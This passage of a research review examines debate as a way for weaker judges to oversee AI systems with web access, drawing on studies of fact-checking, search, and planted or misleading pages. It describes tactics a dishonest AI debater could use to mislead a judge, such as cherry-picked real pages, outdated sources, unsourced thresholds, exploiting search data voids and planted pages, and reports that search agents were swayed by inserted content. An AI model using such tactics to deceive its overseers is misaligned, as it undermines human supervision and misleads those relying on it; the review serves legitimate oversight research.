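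**False denials** occurred when the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the fact-checker answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. False denials caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

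True but irrelevant facts caused about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. In these cases, the judge checked something the dishonest debater had said, found that it was true, and took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole case.

A check is useful only if its result depends on which answer is right. Suppose the text would support a statement 90% of the time if answer A were correct and 20% of the time if B were. Finding that the text supports the statement should then multiply the judge's odds on A by 4.5. If the text would support the statement whichever answer were correct, the result should not change the odds. A judge with one or two checks has to find a statement that distinguishes the answers, which is difficult without understanding the subject.

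The result for 20 checks is encouraging but uncertain, because it comes from only 39 debates. If the true failure rate were still 5.3%, as with five checks, 39 debates would show no failures about 12% of the time. The larger judge also had almost no room to improve, since it was right 98% of the time without any checks. It was as capable as the debaters, and the dishonest one seldom persuaded it. For the smaller judge, the increase from no checks to five is small enough to be due to chance.

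A better fact-checker would remove many of the false denials. Letting the debaters respond to each result might help too. In this experiment, the checking began after the debate had ended, so the honest debater couldn't point out that the text contained nothing about a dispute.

Web searches can go wrong in similar ways. A judge who searches for an honest debater's claim and finds nothing may wrongly decide that it is false. A dishonest debater can cite accurate sources on side issues, and each one the judge checks makes the debater look more trustworthy. A judge who only opens the link completes the first two of the four checks on a citation, but may feel that all four are done.

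### Searching to evaluate false news

The largest experiments on whether searching protects people from false claims come from research on news. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five of them in the United States between 2019 and 2021. They picked popular articles, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate each one. Members of the public then rated the same articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers encouraged some of them to search online first. In the fifth study, they required the search and recorded the results Google returned.

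In every study, searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

| Study | Design | Change in belief in false articles | Change in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points* |
| 3 | As study 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
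| 4 | As study 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points* |
| 5 | Searchers compared with non-searchers, Google required | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

\* Not statistically significant.

In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false.

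Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. Belief in both true and false articles could rise because people could also answer that they couldn't tell. If a judge looks up each debater's main claim and finds both more believable as a result, the judge's accuracy improves only if the true claim gains more. In study 5, belief in true articles rose about four points more than belief in false ones, a gap well within the margin of error. In study 2, belief in false articles rose five points more.

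Aslett and colleagues think the explanation is the quality of the search results, which they measured with ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites for reliability. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in the results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. People who saw many unreliable results were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, while those who saw only highly reliable results were neither more nor less likely to believe it. This doesn't prove that the results changed anyone's mind, because people who typed different searches may have differed in other ways.

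Search results depended heavily on the words people used. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that lockdowns were causing an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of those without it did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase "engineered famine", so the search engine found mainly the sites that did. Aslett and colleagues call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids".

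A dishonest debater could influence the judge's searches without faking anything. The judge's first search will often use words from the debate, some of which the dishonest debater chose. If one of those is a phrase found mainly on sites that support its answer, the judge's independent search may return those same sites. An honest debater could suggest a more neutral search if it recognises the problem.

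Studies 2, 3 and 4 had no comparison group that reconsidered the articles without searching. The fact-checkers disagreed fairly often about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose rating did not depend on a single fact-checker, searching still raised belief in them, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they retested. All the participants judged articles alone, with nobody arguing the other side.

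### Better searches and better forms of help

No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 765 searches about misleading articles from the fifth study. People who recognised an article as false had made slightly more searches than those who didn't (1.8 on average against 1.5), borrowed fewer words from its headline and seen results from more reliable sites.

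Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they do. Their comparison can't establish this, because it leaves out people who didn't search, and someone who already doubts an article may word a search differently. It still suggests that search tips might help, which they tested on 200 people using newly published false articles. Everyone searched, and four of the five groups also saw a tip, such as using their own words or making several searches. The tips did not measurably improve the reliability of the results people saw.

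The most promising tip was to read all the search results before writing another query. Of the people who saw it, 78% recognised their article as false, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. Each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers had not planned to test this difference, so it may be due to chance. A separate simulation in the same paper offers some support for the tip. The more reliable sites tended to appear lower among the top ten results, so a judge who opened only the first two links would often have missed them.

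More checking may not help either. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) compared how people used web search and chat systems to answer questions, some of which had answers from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. People who did more to verify what they found were no more likely to reach the correct answer, particularly on the harder tasks. They may have checked more because they were already struggling, so this is weak evidence that checking doesn't help.

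Human judges may do better when someone else finds the evidence but leaves the conclusion to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written answers, and their accuracy improved. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust better matched its reliability when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the second study by Recchia and colleagues, in which everyone read GPT-4's verdict and reasoning before doing any research. Khan and colleagues similarly found that a model judge did better with quotations alone than with arguments alone.

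A web debate could apply this by showing the judge each side's sources before its arguments. The judge would then form a first impression from the evidence rather than from the more persuasive debater. That would help only if the sources fairly represented what is on the web, but each debater chooses sources that help it win.

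## Automated fact-checking systems that debate over retrieved evidence

Several research groups have built systems that search for evidence about a claim, have models debate that evidence and give a verdict without human help. Researchers can test these systems on hundreds of real claims by comparing their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The systems are designed to check facts accurately, not to test whether a weak judge can supervise debaters who know more.

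### From a claim to a verdict

DebateCV, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Debating Truth*, works in four steps:

1. A retrieval program selects passages about the claim from a store of web pages.
2. Two models receive the same passages. One argues that the claim is true, and the other argues that it is false.
3. After each round, a third model, the moderator, summarises the arguments. It ends the debate once the two sides stop adding anything new.
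4. The moderator gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

One test claim was that New Zealand's abortion law did not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted the claim because parliament had rejected an amendment that would have added this requirement. In the debate, the model arguing against the claim quoted the law, which already required this care, and the moderator ruled the claim false.

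Other systems search during the debate. The agents in *Tool-MAD* look for new evidence each round, and the judge also receives a score for how faithfully each agent's answer reflects the documents it retrieved. A high score means the documents support the answer, but the documents may be wrong.

In most oversight experiments, the debaters can read something that the judge cannot, and the judge is no stronger than they are. In DebateCV, both debaters work from the same passages, so neither can cite a page the other hasn't seen. The moderator may also be stronger than the debaters, as in one version where GPT-4o moderated debates between copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. He et al. trained only the moderator, so the debater defending a false claim had never been rewarded for succeeding.

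### What imperfect retrieval costs

In a test of DebateCV, He and colleagues used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Human annotators had recorded the evidence behind each verdict as questions and answers. The researchers ran the system with this annotated evidence, with passages that a program retrieved from about 1,000 web sources per claim, and with no evidence.

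| Evidence | GPT-4o alone | Debate, untrained GPT-4o moderator | Trained Llama 3.1 8B alone | Debate, trained Llama 3.1 8B moderator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotated | 64.2% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Retrieved | 52.2% | 57.4% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| None | 34.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 65.0% |

When the system with the trained moderator used retrieved passages instead of annotated evidence, its score fell by 11.4 points. Poor search results may explain only part of the drop, because people wrote the annotated evidence as concise answers, which are easier to use than extracts from web pages.

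Debate didn't protect the systems from poor retrieval. Debate's lead over GPT-4o alone fell from 11.6 points with annotated evidence to 5.2 with retrieved passages, and its lead over the trained single model fell from 3.0 to 1.8. A debater could point out a passage that its opponent had ignored, but not one that the retrieval program had missed.

Even the 1.8-point lead may come from training. The debate moderator had a second stage of training on corrected versions of its own mistakes, and the single model did not. Without that stage, debate scored 67.2% on retrieved evidence, three points below the single model. Having agents argue against each other may not explain the gains of the untrained version either. Two GPT-4o agents that cooperated scored 75.2% with annotated evidence and 57.0% with retrieved passages, almost the same as debate, although the debaters used a smaller model.

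Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, point out that fact-checkers had refuted about three in five AVeriTeC claims. A system that always answered "refuted" would score about 60%, more than GPT-4o scored with retrieved passages, either alone or as moderator. The trained moderator's 65.0% with no evidence is also less impressive because the moderator could have learned during training that most of the claims were false.

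### More roles or a larger model

Pavlíček and colleagues removed retrieval to measure what arguing and judging contributed, giving every system the same passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. These passages mixed the annotated evidence with passages about other claims. The researchers chose 105 true claims, 105 false ones, 45 with too little evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence, so a system that always gave the same answer would score at most 35%.

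The study compared single judges with a procedure called a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations that support or contradict the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are exact. A third model, the auditor, reads each quotation without knowing whether the proposer thought it supported or contradicted the claim. A quotation counts only if the auditor and the proposer agree on what it shows. Fixed rules then turn these quotations into a verdict, or the Tribunal abstains.

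In a second test, the researchers withheld the annotated evidence and left only the passages about other claims, so the right response was "not enough information".

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Claims decided with the evidence withheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 43 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 21 |
| Majority of five readings by the 9B judge | 196 | Not tested |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 38 |
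| Tribunal, 9B proposers and 27B auditor | 153 | 25 |

The 9B and 27B judges are models from the same family with about 9 and 27 billion parameters. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one, and the 9B judge's verdict otherwise, gave 195 correct answers. Asking the 9B judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, did just as well with a similar amount of compute.

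The 27B judge scored lower mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge answered that there was not enough information. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are worse judges, because the researchers developed the prompts with the 9B model and turned off reasoning in every model.

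The auditor affected the Tribunal's verdicts more than the proposers did. Tribunals with the same auditor but different proposers reached the same verdict on 85–95% of claims. With the same proposers but an auditor of a different size, agreement fell to 72–75%. Better debaters may therefore make little difference if the judge accepts too little or too much of their evidence.

In an earlier test with retrieved web pages, the Tribunal got 36 of 100 claims right and a single judge got 39, a difference well within the margin of error. The Tribunal needed about 13 times as many model calls.

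### Verdicts without the evidence

Without the annotated evidence, the 9B judge still decided 43 claims (14%) and the 27B judge decided 21 (7%). Of these verdicts, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the fact-checkers' labels, so they weren't random. The models may have memorized the answers, or some of the remaining passages may have been relevant by chance.

Requiring an exact quotation didn't prevent the problem. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one leftover passage mentioned a prank website called React 365, the source of an unrelated story. Both proposers in the all-9B Tribunal quoted this passage as evidence that the claim was false. The auditor agreed, and the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted. The quotation was exact but had nothing to do with the claim.

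A web debate faces the same risk if the judge is a model. The judge could reach the correct verdict because it had memorized the answer, even if the citations were worthless. Researchers might then credit the debate with accuracy that the judge would have had without it.

### Copies of one model reading the same pages

Adding agents helps little if they all make the same mistakes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether the supplied evidence supported a claim, using 1,950 examples from six datasets. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a subject expert. They gave separate judgments, read each other's arguments and judged again, and a fixed rule combined their answers.

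The panel was clearly better than a single GPT-5 mini on two datasets, by 8.5 and 2.0 points, and clearly worse on one, by 4.4 points. The results on the other three were inconclusive. Because the panel used a different model, these figures don't isolate the effect of debate. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model, the panel trailed by 1.3 points on the dataset where it had led by 8.5.

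The panel's second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round, with a median novelty score of 0.07, where zero means no new content. The advocate and the expert also tended to be wrong on the same examples. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the datasets, where 1 means they always erred together. The sceptic was more independent on some datasets, but the other two could outvote it.

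Rewriting the agents' instructions didn't solve this. On a test set of 120 examples, the panel got 49 wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. Ji concludes that discussion mostly changes how willing the panel is to accept claims. This helps when the panel was previously too strict or too lenient, but it adds no evidence.

Ji suggests using different models or giving the agents different evidence, but different models may not be enough. In the fixed-evidence study, the 27B judge and a judge from another company's model family both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

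Live search could give debaters different evidence, since two models arguing for opposite answers would probably search for different things. None of these studies tested whether this makes their errors less alike. Live search would also remove the protection of a shared pool of evidence.

### Evidence that is true but one-sided

Showing the judge what a cherry-picked source leaves out helps only if the judge considers both sides. Xu (2026) tested this in *Cherry-pick Override* on 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The judges received the evidence for and against each claim and could give "conflicting" as a verdict.

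One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models refuted the claim with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu then tested four newer models separately. They chose one side on 21.3–48.0% of the conflicting claims, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both at about 30%, even though they were instructed not to reduce a conflict to one side and were given three worked examples. With neutral instructions, the figures rose to 59–64%.

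The judges could often identify the conflict in the evidence. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each model only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial contradiction. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The test was not reliable enough to draw conclusions about the other two models.

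These results show that the models commit to verdicts too readily, but not necessarily that they accept false claims. If the evidence conflicts, there may be no correct side to choose, and nobody independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels. The models also gave definite verdicts on some claims with too little evidence, so the cause may be a general tendency to avoid inconclusive verdicts.

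DebateCV's untrained Llama moderator erred in the opposite direction, wrongly calling the evidence conflicting 26.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. He et al. suggest that it avoided contradicting either debater. Training reduced the error rate to 1.5% but relied on human verdicts on thousands of claims. Such verdicts are hard to get for the questions that oversight debates are meant to address.

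A dishonest debater could exploit either tendency. A judge that commits too readily may accept an argument built on selective evidence, even after the opponent supplies what was left out. A judge that looks for a compromise may doubt a well-established answer because of a single contrary page. In a debate with only two possible answers, that judge's confidence would be close to 50%.

### Which pages models find convincing

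In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of how models weigh web pages. They used Google to find pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then showed a model one extract supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave. The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and several versions of Llama 2.

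Models tended to favour extracts that closely matched the question. Adding a sentence saying that the text was about that question made an extract more likely to win. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone generally didn't help and sometimes made it less convincing. The models saw no web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have favoured a health agency over an unknown blog.

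Later models do take account of the source, but their preferences are easy to overturn. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred information from governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's information appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's.

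Naming two social media users above a single copy of the information had much less effect than repeating the text, so the models were responding mainly to the repetition and not to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preference. They had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more susceptible. On the web, where many sites copy the same report, a dishonest debater could produce this effect by quoting several of the copies.

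Models can also be swayed by evidence that only looks rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to produce an estimate from four sources that disagreed. One source sometimes gave statistics that were impossible for its study, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of people surveyed. Adding impossible statistics increased a source's influence on the estimate about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

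Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible margin of error every time when it reviewed that claim alone. When it had to combine four sources, it flagged the figure in its reasoning in only 15% of cases, and it usually relied on the source anyway. A checklist of the exact errors to look for reduced its trust in the impossible statistics, but also in valid ones.

In a debate, the honest side could point out a bad statistic to the judge, which might restore the ability the models showed when they reviewed one claim at a time. But in those reviews, all six models also criticised every valid claim. A dishonest debater might therefore discredit a sound study just by asking the judge to look for flaws. Neither possibility has been tested directly.

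### Using a model to judge a web debate

A model judge needs to read the evidence itself, and using a stronger model doesn't change that. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that could and could not see the source behind an answer. On 1,100 human-labelled claims, judges wrongly rejected 43% of supported claims without the source and 15% with it. In a web debate, the judge therefore needs the relevant part of each page, including the text around any quotation.

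Giving the judge a search tool may not be enough, because the judge may not open the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised models' accuracy on factual claims by 27–42 points, but that the models often relied on the short extracts in the search results. Depending on the model, they answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening a page. Of these answers, 6.4% misrepresented a cited source, compared with 2.3% when the models opened a page and cited it. Some of this difference may be due to differences in the difficulty of the questions.

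The judge also has to be good enough to benefit from what it reads. Carro and colleagues found that one small model became much less accurate after reading debates. A panel of stronger judges may look more reliable than it is, because models can agree and still be wrong. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, had six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rate replies in debates that used retrieved arguments. In one exchange, a system meant to challenge the user argued for the user's own position that the Earth is not flat. All six models rated the reply as meeting all four standards for a good response, while the human annotators said it met none.

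These studies suggest two checks for any experiment with a model judge. Researchers can replace the debaters' evidence with unrelated passages, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, to see how often the judge reaches the same verdict. They can also add duplicate copies of one side's pages. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to repetition, which favors the side with more copied pages whether or not it is right.

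## Whether the side with the wrong answer can find sources

Web access is most likely to mislead the judge if a dishonest debater can usually find a credible page supporting the wrong answer. In the small model of sources, the chance of finding one is *d*. Nobody appears to have measured *d* directly by giving a model wrong answers to defend, letting it search the web and counting how often it finds such a page. But researchers have measured how often search results disagree, how much the wording of a search affects the results and how models respond to planted pages.

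### Finding false sources about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides some indirect evidence that sources for false claims are harder to find. When the researchers prepared the study, they found plenty of factual sources on the COVID-19 claims, but for the false side they often had to run targeted searches of unreliable sites or look at lower-ranked results.

Sources supporting false claims therefore took more work to find, which favours the honest debater if each side gets only one or two searches. But the researchers did find them, and a model can easily run many searches. COVID-19 attracted an unusual amount of misinformation, however, so the same effort might fail on other subjects.

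A dishonest debater may not need unreliable sites. In one of the published debates, one side defended the false claim that children have a "significantly high risk" of complications from the coronavirus. It cited the Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but its facts were mostly about babies, children with other health conditions and a rare inflammatory syndrome. The other side replied that only 1.5% of infected children had needed hospital care, but the model judging the debate accepted the false claim.

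### How often search results disagree

Conflicting search results are common even for simple factual questions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for 1,510 questions chosen because each had a single clear answer. For about 25% of them, the top ten results contained at least two different answers. The rate was about 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how".

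Two different answers to such a question can't both be right, so a wrong answer appeared among the first ten results about a quarter of the time, even though nobody was searching for one. This is only a rough guide to *d*, because a debater has to defend one particular wrong answer and the page may support a different one. The count also depends on a single annotator per question, and one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions and agreed only moderately with the annotators about which ones had conflicts.

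Counting pages often doesn't settle which answer is right, since only 29% of the questions with conflicts had an answer that at least half of the pages supported. Yet the reason annotators gave most often for choosing an answer was that more pages supported it.

Most of these disagreements probably don't come from deliberate falsehoods. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues had annotators read the search results for 458 questions and classify any disagreement.

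| What the search results contained | Questions |
|---|---:|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that are compatible | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

The researchers picked many of the questions because they were likely to produce conflicts, so the table doesn't show how common conflicts are. It does give some idea of what a dishonest debater would find. Outdated pages caused 12 times as many conflicts as misinformation, and at least one example of misinformation was trivial, a page that gave the date a television season ended as its release date. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most misleading pages out of the top ten. But the annotators were experts in language and may have classed some false scientific claims as differences of opinion.

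Wrong numbers may be easier to support with sources than wrong yes-or-no answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared 322 pairs of answers to searches about pregnancy or baby care. Each pair was an AI summary and a web page extract that Google displayed for the same search. The two contradicted each other on 11.1% of yes-or-no questions and gave different numbers on 34.2% of questions such as "how much" or "how long".

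### How the wording of a search changes the results

A debater can word its searches to suit the answer it wants. Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, measured how much wording affects search results on TikTok, using 30 new accounts and 84 different searches about breast cancer.

When searches used clinical language, such as "core needle biopsy breast", 6–7% of the relevant videos contained possible misinformation. The figure was about 54% for searches that sought alternative remedies or expressed distrust of doctors. Some of those searches, such as "refused chemo breast cancer", didn't mention a remedy. Searches for other patients' experiences also used everyday language, but their figure was only 3–4%, so everyday language wasn't the cause.

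A model labelled each video from a single screenshot, though the researchers checked its labels against human labels. TikTok is also very different from the wider web, so the rates may not be the same for a debater using Google.

The wording of a search question can also determine which genuine sources a debater sees. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, asked two AI search systems why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. Only 16% of the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited for either question appeared in both answers, compared with 31% for Perplexity. When both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it.

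Two debaters seeking support for opposite answers could therefore find largely separate sets of real pages. An honest debater that searches only for its own side might never see the evidence it has to rebut. It could reduce this risk by also running its opponent's likely searches.

The effect of wording varies between search engines. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) compared neutral and negative searches about LGBTIQ+ topics. Negative wording clearly changed the political slant of results on two smaller engines, Mojeek and Yandex, but had little effect on Google and Bing. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), however, found an effect on Google and Bing, where neutral searches returned the most reliable news sources. Both studies rated the sites, not the truth of individual pages.

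In 2008, *The Impact of Inaccurate Internet Health Information* reported that a Google search for "vaccine danger" returned no accurate site on the first page. Google's results have probably improved on some subjects since then.

The judge can also slant a search without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found across 21 studies that people chose search terms matching what they already believed. Generally fewer than 10% did so knowingly, according to Scientific American. Prompting people to correct for this did little. Changing the search engine to return broader results worked better and encouraged people to update their beliefs. A web debate could use a similar tool so that whoever searches also sees pages their search terms would have excluded.

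### Pages planted to influence a model

Anyone can publish a page designed to appear in search results, so a dishonest debater may find a source that somebody wrote to support the wrong answer. Researchers test this by adding false pages to the search results a model receives, without publishing them online.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles in total. The models couldn't have learned about these worlds in training, so they had to search for every answer. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. In those runs, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%.

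Several other articles contradicted the false one. The models could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits but used few of them. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page visits per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. The false article lowered accuracy only from 98% to 93% for a small group of people using the same search tool, so the evidence was good enough to answer the questions.

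These models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted pages promoting a product or service into real search results about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then counted how often each of 13 models recommended it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did and GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of cases, but Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%.

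On average, a single page posing as an authority succeeded 14.2% of the time, while several pages that appeared to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time. When the planted pages also cited one another, the rate was 37.2%. Repeating the same source made no difference, but Schuster and colleagues found that open models gave more weight to repeated text. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear how much repetition would help a dishonest debater.

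A model that rejects planted pages may also reject real ones. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised against a genuine AI agent framework in 8 of 10 cases with no planted content. A judge that suspicious would resist false sources but might also dismiss the honest debater's good ones.

None of these tests included an opposing debater. An honest debater would have a reason to find the articles that GPT-5 never looked for, and to show the judge that only one source supported the false claim. That argument would be weaker if several planted pages appeared to agree. The tests also assumed that the planted page reached the model. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) did the same, inserting misleading material into the sources available to research agents. Such experiments measure the effect of a false page once a model has found it, but the chance of finding one on the live web remains unknown.

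### Misleading the judge with real pages

A dishonest debater can argue for the wrong answer without finding a page that states it, by using an accurate page misleadingly. It can do this in several ways, and each calls for a different rebuttal.

One way to support a wrong answer is to cite a page that used to be right. If the question is how many countries have legalised same-sex marriage, a debater can choose among pages giving 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. The honest debater can reply with a newer page and, ideally, a record of what changed. The judge then needs to know the date of the information on each page, which may be older than the page itself, but may not think to check it. In the test by Liu and colleagues, annotators cited recency as a reason for choosing an answer less often than the number of pages or the reputation of the source.

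The COVID-19 experiment provides little evidence about this tactic, because the researchers left out claims whose truth depended on the date. Old pages are likely to be a bigger problem in subjects such as software, where the correct answer can change with each release.

A debater defending the wrong answer can also cite a single study with an unusual result. The honest debater's best reply is to cite a review of all the relevant studies, or several better studies that disagree. The judge has to know why a review normally outweighs a single study, and whether the review covers the same question. Without a review, the honest debater can still explain why the study is unrepresentative.

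In another of the published COVID-19 debates, the claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The claim was labelled false, but the side defending it cited a British study of plasma donors in which 43% of men and 29% of women had enough antibodies to take part in a trial. The other side conceded that men might produce more at first but argued that their levels fell faster. The judge began with the right answer but switched to the wrong one, and said that the dishonest side had won "hands down".

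The honest debater never asked whether people who donate plasma are typical of everyone exposed to the virus. To accept that objection, the judge would need to know how the donors got into the study. The claim was also ambiguous because it didn't specify how long after exposure to measure the antibodies. Some of the dishonest side's apparent wins may come from questions like this, where the wrong answer is partly right.

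The third way is to cite a true fact about a slightly different question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested how easily this misleads models. They rewrote each test question so that it had a different answer, and added accurate pages about the rewritten version to the search results. For example, a model asked for the official Best Picture winner at the Oscars might find a page about the film the presenters first announced by mistake.

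Across 12 pairings of a model and a set of questions, these pages lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. Telling a model to check each piece of evidence against the exact terms of the question helped a little. GPT-5 mini gave the answer to the neighbouring question 14.3% of the time with this instruction and 20.7% without it.

The honest debater can answer by naming the condition that the page doesn't meet, such as "official" in the Oscar example. This needs no new source, but the judge has to understand why the condition matters, which is easy for an Oscar and harder for a legal test or a chemical reaction.

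A related tactic is to present a real risk without saying how rare it is, as in the debate about children. The honest debater can supply the overall rate, but the judge has to see that the claim depends on that rate and not on how serious the worst cases are. The omission may not look suspicious, because ordinary AI answers often leave out the rate too. When Wong and colleagues asked Google and Perplexity about the complications of medical procedures, only 4–5% of the answers gave statistics on how often those complications occur.

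### Sources that do not say what the debater claims

The simplest tactic for the debater with the wrong answer is to cite a page that doesn't support the claim. The honest debater can quote the relevant passage, or point out that there isn't one. The judge can check a short, clear page by reading it, but may need to know the subject to tell whether a statement on a technical page means the same thing as the claim.

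AI systems often cite sources that don't support their claims, even when the task doesn't call for misleading anyone. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which search at length and write a report. The deep research systems' citations were accurate only 40–80% of the time. For Perplexity's deep research system, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in the sources it listed. Listing more sources didn't guarantee better support.

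A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation directly after a claim supported it for only 30–46% of claims. Other claims had support from the answer's other citations, or from search results that the model had read but not cited. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a medical audit, citations did not support 52.9% of the cited statements that the researchers could check.

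A debater that cites as carelessly as these systems do will have many citations fail even when it has the right answer. Its opponent can expose those failures, and a judge who punishes every bad citation may then reject a true claim. Researchers could reduce this risk by having a program check each side's citations before the judge sees them, so that the honest debater can replace the weak ones.

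A judge who checks the citation may still miss that another step in the argument has no source. In a third COVID-19 debate, the false claim was that the virus was genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins. The dishonest side cited a paper for a genetic match of 90.32% and the honest side cited a figure of 91%, but they disagreed about what the number meant. The dishonest side said virologists require more than 95% to call viruses closely related, and gave no source for this threshold.

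The judge, a model, twice asked for more context on the threshold. The dishonest debater repeated the threshold, still without a source, and won. Every citation for the percentage could have been accurate and still not supported the conclusion. The honest debater could have pointed out that the whole argument depended on an unsourced threshold. The judge could have accepted this point without knowing the correct threshold, because it only needed to see that the dishonest debater hadn't given a source.

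### Common misconceptions and obscure questions

How easily the dishonest debater can find support probably depends on the question. Many pages repeat a common misconception, but usually many also correct it. *HealthContradict* (2025) collected web documents about 81 health questions, focusing on documents that experts had judged relevant and credible. It matched them into 920 contradictory pairs, each with one document supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer. It kept only questions with documents on both sides, so it can't show how common such questions are.

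Models can pick up such misconceptions from ordinary searches. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared a model's answers to health questions with and without Google. When the search changed an answer, the new answer was usually more accepting of a risky treatment, often because the model had found an unreliable source that nobody had planted, such as a personal blog.

Both sides may fail to find a page that answers an obscure technical question, such as whether the latest version of a little-used software library handles a particular error. No website has a reason to spread a false answer, but the correct one may not be online either. The closest search results will probably describe another version or a similar library. These pages can mislead in the same way as those in the Oscar example, and an honest debater could misread them as easily as a dishonest one could exploit them.

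The small model of sources shows why these cases differ. In the invented figures below, the honest debater again discredits 60% of bad sources and the dishonest debater 10% of good ones.

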